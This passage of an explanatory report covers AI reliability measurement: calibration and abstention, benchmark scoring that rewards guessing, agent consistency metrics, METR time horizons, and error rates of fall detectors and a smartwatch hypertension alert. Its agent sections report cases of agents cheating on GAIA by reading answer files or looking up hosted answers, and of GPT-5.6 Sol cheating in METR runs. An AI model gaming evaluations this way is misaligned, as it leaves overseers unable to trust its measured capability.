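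The two studies seem to disagree about stated confidence, but they tested different kinds of model. Ou and colleagues based their overall ranking on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and found that self-judgement improved with size. Del and colleagues used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and let them reason first. Neither study covers the strongest current models, so a developer should compare the methods that need little computation on its own model and questions. A system that acts over many steps needs further tests, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole task.

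### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge collection of text, and post-training adjusts it to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai and colleagues give a different explanation of false answers for each stage.

For pretraining, they turn the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and prove that

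rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the ratio of valid to wrong responses and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.5%. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is zero, the model must produce false statements at least 19% of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is well calibrated. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid every error, but it would match the training text very poorly.

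Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives partial credit. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 300 and scores 70% on a benchmark that gives no credit for this. The other guesses on those 300, gets 60 right and scores 76%, even though it gives 240 false answers.

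### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule with points instead of costs. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

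At a threshold of 75%, the cautious model still scores 700 points. The guessing model scores 700 + 60 − 240 × 3 = 40.

Stating the confidence threshold lets testers check whether a model adjusts to it. The model should answer fewer questions at 90% than at 50%, and its accuracy on those it answers should stay above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised tests of false answers would have little influence if the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

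### Objections and tests of abstention

The penalty can only help a model that can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and equally confident in every answer, the best policy is to decline every question at a threshold of 75% and answer every question at a threshold of 50%.

Like benchmarks, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives models an incentive to guess. Many developers use this method to train models to produce answers that people rate highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that using language models as judges makes the problem worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not change these preferences.

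Another objection is that false answers are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and decline the rest. Both can be right, because Xu and colleagues count declining as a failure to match the truth, while Kalai and colleagues don't count it as a false answer.

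The main weakness of the argument about benchmarks is a lack of direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues offer proofs and a review of benchmarks, but no experiment in which developers change the scoring and train a model on it. They also acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" does not reflect how serious an error is.

Tests show that models rarely abstain on their own. In *Why Don't You Know?*, five models, including GPT-4.1, never declined a question that had an answer, although they got between 5% and 35% of the single-answer questions wrong. The prompts didn't invite them to decline or mention a penalty, so the result is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' explanation but doesn't test their remedy. Training can change this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' method first teaches a model to abstain when uncertain, but then needs a second stage to restore the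 model's general abilities.

### How post-training changes calibration

Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which encourages calibration, but post-training often maximises a reward instead. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites several studies in which models' stated confidence was too high, especially after RLHF, and changed with the wording of the request.

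A post-trained model's confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Why Don't You Know?* reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on clear questions with one answer, although this figure is based on only 28 wrong answers.

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately is difficult. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to report how consistent its sampled answers were. Nearly all the training examples had high confidence, so the best way to fit them was to report 95% every time.

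### An unclear question or missing knowledge

When a model is uncertain, the right response depends on the cause. If the question is unclear, the model should request clarification. If it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or decline to answer. If several answers are correct, it can give one of them.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that whether a model is ignorant or a question has several right answers can't be determined from the spread of the model's answers alone. Suppose a model is asked for one of the three things a fire needs, and divides its answers about equally between "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen". The entropy of its answers is about 1.1, but every answer is right. If it divided its answers equally between three dates for one event, the entropy would be the same, but at least two-thirds of the answers would be wrong. A wide spread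 does imply ignorance on ordinary quiz questions, which have one right answer, and this is why the usual methods do well on them.

Tomov and colleagues found that methods for measuring uncertainty were close to random on questions with several right answers. But they define a model's uncertainty by how far its answers depart from the frequencies of the right answers in a large body of text. A model that always gives the same right answer, such as "heat", would count as badly wrong by this measure, even though it would satisfy a user who wanted one correct example.

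*Why Don't You Know?* uses a simpler standard, whether each response was acceptable. It tests 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers and one too vague to answer. The AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.92 on the single-answer questions to 0.63 on those with several answers, and to 0.66 on a mix of single-answer and vague ones. Having several right answers made the models look less certain. Vague questions made them look more certain, because they picked one interpretation and stuck to it. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 never did. More limited tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline in the performance of the uncertainty measures.

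One practical way to test whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question is to clarify the question and see whether the uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a language model to classify the cause of differing answers as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. Clarification reduced uncertainty most when the cause was classified as ambiguity, by 28% to 67% depending on the model and the question set, and least when it was classified as missing knowledge.

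Suppose someone asks when the pool opens in a town with an indoor and an outdoor pool. The software can write out both readings of the question and sample ten answers to each. If all ten indoor answers are 7 a.m. and all ten outdoor answers are 10 a.m., the entropy is 0.69 overall but zero within each reading, so the assistant should ask which pool the person means. If the answers to each reading are split evenly between the two times, the entropy is 0.69 both overall and within each reading. Asking which pool they mean wouldn't help, so the assistant should look up the hours. The test depends on finding the right readings, so it will miss the ambiguity if the model has no record of the outdoor pool.

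## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Two customer-service agents can each complete 90% of their tasks but differ in consistency. Agent A might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while Agent B has a 90% chance of success on each run of any task. If a company picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the chance of eight successes is 90% for Agent A and 0.9⁸, or 43%, for Agent B. The company can find the tasks that Agent A fails and give them to people, but it can't predict which of Agent B's runs will fail.

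Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Agent B has the higher pass@8, at almost 100% compared with 90% for the other agent. Pass@k suits work where a checker can pick out one good attempt, such as a mathematical proof. Pass^k is better suited to a refund desk, where each customer gets one attempt and expects the same treatment as the previous customer.

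Testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. If an agent completes a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Raising the average success rate to the power k ignores the differences between tasks, and would give Agent A 43% instead of 90%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

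Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety is how often and how seriously it breaks the rules. The researchers measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of the 15 agents they tested.

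| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
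| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed names and formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
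| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. With five runs, either five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The first version of the formula contained a mistake that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0.

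The corrected score is still slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs, chance alone raises its average score to 0.2. Correcting for this would lower the best score in the table from 0.87 to about 0.84 and the worst from 0.55 to about 0.44.

Prompt robustness is

min(accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with original instructions, 1).

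If an agent completes 70% of tasks with the original wording and 63% with new wordings, it scores 0.9, the ratio of the second rate to the first. This ratio compares only totals, so it can miss changes that cancel out. An agent that completed tasks 1 to 7 of ten with the original wording and tasks 4 to 10 with the new one would score a perfect 1, even though its result changed with the wording on six of the ten tasks.

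### How the experiment worked

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues gave them 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps.

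Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random text sampling where a model allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in parallel computation. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction. In other runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability or changed the names and formats the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the record for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

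While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The folder with each task's input also held the correct answer, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. An agent that looks up answers appears both accurate and consistent. A missing software component also lowered accuracy by making agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and these repeated failures counted as consistent too. The researchers fixed these problems, which show that a high consistency score can come from the test setup.

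### What the agents got wrong

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench. On GAIA it barely improved, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, despite being more accurate.

Consistency was the most persistent weakness. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. All 15 agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. A change in order is harmless if an agent swaps two database lookups, but not if it sometimes issues a refund before checking who is asking for it.

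In the robustness tests, most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction could reduce their accuracy by up to a quarter. The injected faults were a small selection of what can go wrong in a real system, so the near-perfect scores on the fault tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they look.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The tracker's most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks, but its AUROC was only 0.54, close to chance. Its Brier metric was 0.81, lower than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence every time. The next two agents by accuracy would also have scored higher by always reporting their average success rate, so a user could learn little from their confidence about which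 results to check.

The newest models broke far fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents averaged 0.5 or more on the severity scale described earlier, where a medium violation counts 0.5. An average of 0.5 could mean that all the violations were medium, or that two-thirds were minor and one-third severe, so a company would need to see the number of violations at each severity level.

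### Limits of the experiment

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They used one scaffold per benchmark, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, and another scaffold might give different results. Their safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Turning off random sampling may have made agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy.

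The samples are also small. With 26 airline tasks, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 80% can reach about 15 percentage points, because repeating a task five times adds little information if the result is always the same. As with the five hospitals, five runs of a task without a failure leave an upper limit of 45% on its failure rate. The experiment can therefore identify agents that are often inconsistent, but not those that fail a familiar task once in a hundred runs.

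### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Reliability is worth measuring separately from capability because two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can fail in different ways, as Agents A and B do. One objection is that reliability will arrive with capability, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition and can be calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but point out that agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

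The tracker's figures support the objection more than this reply suggests. Its six most accurate agents are also its six most reliable, and across all 15 the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because the overall score includes the Brier metric. An agent that always states its true average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time, but only 0.75 if it is right half the time.

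Accuracy is a much poorer guide to the separate metrics. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it kept failing the same ones. An agent with 50.3% accuracy had an outcome consistency of only 0.55. Someone choosing between agents should therefore look at the metrics that matter for the job. Consistency is vital in an agent that processes refunds but can be unwanted in a brainstorming tool, which should produce new ideas each time.

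Higher accuracy also doesn't remove the difference between Agents A and B over many repetitions. If both succeeded 99% of the time, the chance of 100 successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would be 99% for A and 37% for B.

### How errors build up over a long task

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one uncaught error ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it about 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. It could reach the same success rate by noticing and repairing nine in ten of its errors, which would cut the rate of uncaught errors from 1% to 0.1% per step.

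This calculation, the same as the one for a month of voice commands, assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a run that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing at the next step. Testers can check this assumption without knowing the hazard. If it holds, the length at which success falls to 80% should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the length at which it falls to 50%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes both lengths for software tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not by how long the agent runs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which a fitted curve puts its chance of success at 50%, and the 80% horizon works the same way. METR uses the curve

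ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and α and β are numbers fitted to each agent's results.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Given the 50% horizon, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The earlier model o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, and a constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at 30 minutes. Both agents failed short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts. The curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives it a 24% chance of completing a nine-hour task, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

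### Why the simple model fails

AI agents' average success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard (chance of failure per step) would allow, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% for half of all tasks and 2% for the other half. Average success is then 82% at 20 steps, 52% at 100 and 34% at 400. A single hazard that matched the 52% would give 88% at 20 steps and 7% at 400. Average success falls more slowly than that because most of the successes on very long tasks come from the easy half.

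Repeated runs provide more direct evidence of this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If length alone determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 7% of these tasks and failed all six times on fewer than 5%. GPT-5 was therefore between Agent A and Agent B, and its 50% horizon did not mean that it had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

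Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They let difficulty follow any pattern that fitted the data, as long as it never fell as tasks got longer. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 90% chance of success on a 2-minute task would have only a 21% chance on a 30-minute task.

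GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in the flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. This makes the comparison of horizons less certain. The pattern of repeated successes and failures doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence against the simple model.

Data on very long tasks are sparse and sometimes odd. A comment under *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* notes that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. The few long tasks in the collection may have happened to suit those models.

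### The latest horizons

METR's horizons have grown very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in November, using a collection with longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under a constant hazard, or about 7 hours if the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held.

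Estimates of long time horizons are much rougher than those for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty was a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 collection, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizon of any one model.

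The definition of failure can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated in some runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Someone who wants the work done without cheating should use the lower figure.

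METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although many users would care about it most. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon, assuming a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes, while extending METR's curve to 99% gives about 30 seconds.

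Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. By Naam's numbers, the horizons at 80% success were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes for Google's, and the benchmark projections were 33 and 41 times as long.

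The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam converted scores on a different index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and real workloads can include requests that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of requests at every task length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% time horizon. But other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

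### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated tasks

If an agent reports its confidence at every step, multiplying these figures can give the wrong probability of completing the task, even when the agent is calibrated at each step. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose both steps of a two-step task succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the agent completes the task half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the agent is still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but it never completes the task.

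The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5%, not the 81% expected if they were independent. The correct calculation multiplies the chances that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, here 0.9 × 0.95. This still assumes that one failed step ruins the task. An agent that retries a failed search can still complete the task, so testers should compare its confidence with the final outcome.

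Later steps often build on earlier ones, so steps tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues found this positive dependence in both models they tested in ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents carry out household tasks through text. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance of getting that far without an error. On chains of questions, they found only weak evidence of positive dependence, in one of four conditions. Because positive dependence makes the product too low, it can't by itself explain why an agent greatly overestimates its chances. Testers of such an agent should check its confidence in each step.

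Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration at set checkpoints, for example by comparing the agent's estimate at step 10 with whether it eventually completed the task. They tested four models this way on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Combining all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the tasks, just as averaging over day and night images can hide overconfidence at night. Testers should report each stage separately and include the number of runs that reached it, because few runs may reach the later stages. With a 2% chance of error at each step, only about 364 of 1,000 runs would complete 50 steps without an error.

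## Judging systems that run continuously in everyday life

An ambient system runs in the background all day and acts without a request, unlike an agent, which starts when someone gives it a task and stops when the task ends. One example is a ceiling sensor that calls for help when an elderly resident falls. Such a system makes so many decisions that even a tiny error rate produces regular mistakes, and the events it is meant to detect are so rare that most of its alarms can be false. Usually nobody checks for events it misses. It also affects people who never agreed to test it, such as a visitor who walks under the sensor and wouldn't know where to report an error.

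### False alarms from a fall detector

Two rates describe a detector. Sensitivity is the share of real events it detects, and specificity is the share of non-events it correctly ignores. Suppose a fall detector makes a decision every ten seconds. That is 6 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 decisions a day, nearly all of them about someone who has not fallen. A specificity of 99.9% sounds excellent, but it produces

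8,640 × 0.001 = 8.6 false alarms a day.

A household that will accept one false alarm a month needs a specificity of 1 − 1/(8,640 × 30), or about 99.9996%.

Most alarms would be false even then, because real falls are so rare. If the resident falls once a year and the detector catches 95% of falls, 12 false alarms a year would mean only about 7% of alarms were real. At 99.9% specificity, about one alarm in 3,300 would be real, and the family would have stopped responding long before it came.

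A laboratory test can easily miss this problem. Suppose the detector makes no mistakes on 500 falls and 500 ordinary movements. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% per decision, or about 52 false alarms a day. Testers therefore need long recordings of ordinary life and should report false alarms per day or month rather than specificity alone.

### Why successive decisions are not independent

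The detector averages 8.6 false decisions a day whether or not its errors are related, but the number of separate alarms depends on whether they are. Someone who lies on the sofa for an hour gives the detector 360 nearly identical pieces of data. If it mistakes the sofa for the floor, it may be wrong 360 times in a row. One such hour every six weeks would account for all the errors at 99.9% specificity, and the family would get one long false alarm in that time instead of nine short ones a day.

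Sounding the alarm only after three positive decisions in a row also helps less when errors are related. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, and a false alarm would occur about once in 317 years. But if a false positive has a 90% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs that average ten decisions, with about 0.86 runs a day. Since 81% of these runs last at least three decisions, the rule still leaves 0.7 false alarms a day, or about five a week.

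Repeating the same measurement adds little when the cause of the error is still there. A fall detector needs different evidence, such as whether the person gets up within a minute or replies when asked through a speaker if they are all right. Waiting for this evidence also delays help for someone who really has fallen.

Related errors also affect the test. Showing that false alarms occur no more than once a month takes about 90 days without a false alarm. Ninety days in a single home without a dog would provide little evidence about homes with dogs. Testing in thirty homes for three days each would produce the same number of decisions in much more varied conditions.

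### Counting the falls it missed

Checking random stretches of a fall detector's log would be unlikely to reveal missed falls, because if someone falls once a year, only about one ten-second stretch in 3.2 million contains the start of a fall. Testers can ask volunteers to fall onto mats, but this introduces a distribution shift, because a healthy volunteer falls differently from a frail person sliding down a wall.

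Another option is to compare the detector with a separate record, such as a diary. If residents write down 50 falls and the detector raises an alarm for 30 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 60%. This estimate assumes that the detector does equally well on the falls residents didn't write down. If residents tend to forget slow, soft falls, and the detector misses those too, its real sensitivity is lower.

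### The Apple Watch hypertension alert

A fall needs a response within minutes, but high blood pressure does its damage over years, so Apple could build a blood pressure alert that collects data for a month before each decision. The watch's optical sensor, which measures changes in blood volume through the skin, records 60 seconds of data about every two hours while the wearer is sitting still (Apple, 2025). One model extracts features from each recording, and others turn the features into a risk score. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days, and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold. It makes about 12 decisions a year for each user, compared with the fall detector's three million.

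Apple tested the feature on adults with no previous diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their own blood pressure with an arm cuff. The cuff readings determined who counted as having hypertension. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 provided enough data. The summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) published with its clearance letter gives a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. By Apple's count, 241 of the 585 people with hypertension got an alert, as did 99 of the 1,278 without it.

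Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alerts low. According to a document from Japan's regulator, PMDA, the feature had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It does better on severe cases, with a sensitivity of 53.7% for stage 2 hypertension and 29.6% for stage 1. Of the 99 false alerts, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but below the cut-off for hypertension, and some of them may have benefited from the warning. Apple's statement that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension is generous, since the actual figure is 41%.

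### What an alert means at two base rates

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a system is right about people whose condition is already known. A user wants to know the chance of having hypertension given an alert or no alert, which also depends on the base rate. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* describes a study that took base rates from a national survey of US adults. Among people with no known hypertension, 14% of those under 30 had it, compared with 45% of those aged 60 and over. Applying Apple's results to 1,000 people in each group gives the following numbers.

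| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, alert | 58 | 185 |
| Hypertension, no alert | 82 | 265 |
| No hypertension, alert | 66 | 42 |
| No hypertension, no alert | 794 | 508 |
| **Chance of hypertension after an alert** | 47% | 81% |
| **Chance of hypertension after no alert** | 9% | 34% |

The study's figures are the same, except that the figure for younger people without an alert is 10%, probably because of rounding. A young adult who gets an alert has close to an even chance of having hypertension, and an older adult who gets no alert still has about a one-in-three chance.

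The calculation is shorter with odds, the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it. An alert multiplies the odds by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), here 0.412/0.077 = 5.4. The absence of an alert multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, here 0.588/0.923 = 0.64. An alert is therefore fairly strong evidence at any base rate, while the absence of one lowers the odds by only about a third.

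Both calculations assume the feature works equally well at every age, but Apple's trial suggests it doesn't. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, while specificity was 1.09 times as high. A sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 86% in the older group would roughly fit these ratios and the overall results. With those values, the chance of hypertension after an alert would be about 75% for people over 60, rather than 81%.

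### Wearing the watch for longer

A user who keeps wearing the watch gets a new decision every 30 days, and each one could be a false alert. If the errors were independent, 0.923⁶, or 62%, of people without hypertension would get through six decisions without a false alert. In a two-year study of 187 such people, the figure was 86.4% (95% interval, 80.2% to 92.5%), according to the FDA summary. Most people who got a false alert got their first one in the first month.

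So the errors tend to recur in the same people, perhaps because of something lasting about their blood vessels, and most users will never get a false alert. But a second alert adds little evidence to the first, so anyone who gets an alert should check with a cuff rather than wait for another.

The watch probably misses the same people repeatedly, too. If each month gave an independent 41.2% chance of detection, 96% of people with hypertension would get an alert within six months, but if the watch missed the same people every month, the figure would stay near 41%. The summary reports the long-term specificity but not the long-term sensitivity, so a user can't tell how reassuring six months without an alert should be.

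Frequent measurements can give many people false alerts even when few readings are wrong. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, 3,820 people in Japan with hypertension used a home heart monitor for three months. The device looks for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. It gave 1,700 people at least one "possible AF" alert, but doctors who examined the recordings confirmed AF in only 220. If all 220 had received alerts, the device also alerted 1,480 of the 3,600 people without confirmed AF, or 41%. A device that wrongly flagged 0.6% of readings from people without AF could produce that result if people took one reading a day and the errors were independent.

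### What silence hides

Suppose a million people who have never been diagnosed with hypertension turn on the Apple Watch feature, and 30% of them have it. In the first month, about 54,000 people would get a false alert, and about 176,000 people with hypertension would get no alert. Many of those who got a false alert would check with a cuff or a doctor and discover the mistake. People whose hypertension was missed would have no reason to check, so no one would record an error. Missed cases would be more than three times as common as false alerts, but anyone judging the feature by complaints would think false alerts were the main problem.

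The base rate of 30% is realistic. ConsultantLive reports that, in the Utah study's results for all eligible US adults, 69.1% of people with an alert would have hypertension and 79% of those without one would not. Both figures fit a base rate of about 30%. A watch can also give no alert because it has too little data, which happened to 83 of 1,942 participants in the Japanese regulator's account of the trial.

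Collecting more alerts doesn't show how many cases a device misses. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes three studies of irregular-heartbeat alerts from Apple, Huawei and Fitbit devices. Together, the studies enrolled more than a million people and reported how many got an alert. Yet according to the article, the watches' sensitivity in different populations is unknown. Measuring it requires independent heart recordings from people who did not get an alert, which is expensive when few of them have the condition.

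When a condition is common, a modest random sample of people who received no alert is enough to estimate how many of them have it. If a clinic gave blood pressure cuffs to 300 such people and 21% turned out to have hypertension, the margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points. Apple's trial likewise had everyone use a cuff, whether or not the watch alerted them.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the worst failures of this kind also weaken people's ability to notice errors. They call a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much the evidence justifies "calibration debt". Months of apparently good service increase reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The argument is plausible for the watch, because someone who takes the absence of an alert as a sign of good health may skip the blood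 pressure check that would have revealed what the watch missed. But the article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens. The Utah researchers raise the same concern about false reassurance, but they do not measure it either.

### Uncertainty flags for activity recognition

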